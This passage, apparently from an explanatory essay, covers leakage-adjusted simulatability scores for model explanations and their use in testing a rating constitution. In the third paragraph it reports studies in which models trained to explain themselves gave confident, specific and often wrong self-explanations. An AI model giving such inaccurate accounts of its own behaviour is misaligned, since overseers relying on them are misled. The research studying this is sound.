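Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer, and without explanations the observer is right 60% of the time in both the leaking and non-leaking groups. With explanations, accuracy rises to 100% in the leaking group and 65% in the non-leaking group. Overall accuracy improves by 33 points, but the adjusted score, which averages the two groups' gains equally, is (40 + 5)/2 = 22.5.

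The original experiments used T5, a small and now outdated language model, as the observer, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Explanations written by people scored 14.7 on commonsense questions and 4.3 on a test of logical relations between sentences. On the second test, T5 predicted 93.7% of one model's answers when given that model's explanations, but the explanations scored −15.8 because those that didn't leak the answer tended to make T5's predictions worse. Crowdworkers' ratings of explanations correlated with leakage but not with the adjusted score, so people may find an explanation convincing partly because it repeats the answer.

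About 97% of the human explanations for the logic test leaked the answer, so the adjustment let the remaining 3% determine half the score. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that the adjustment may not work when leakage is so common. A constitution written before anyone looks at the test pairs can't contain their answers, but a criterion about whether the user says thank you can still reveal the verdict on a dialogue.

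Recent counterfactual tests have examined language models' explanations of their own behaviour, with mixed results. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), these explanations helped predict the behaviour of every model tested. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which covers mistakes and unusual behaviour, ordinary explanations helped none of five observers. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped the weaker observers but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

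The result therefore depends on the observer as well as the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) adds that an improvement near zero may mean only that the observer already predicted well without help. Similarly, a good constitution can produce little improvement when the judge already predicts well without one.

In a counterfactual test of a constitution, the observer would read the criteria and predict which response raters would prefer in edited pairs, such as the bike-tour pairs that make them choose between length and detail.
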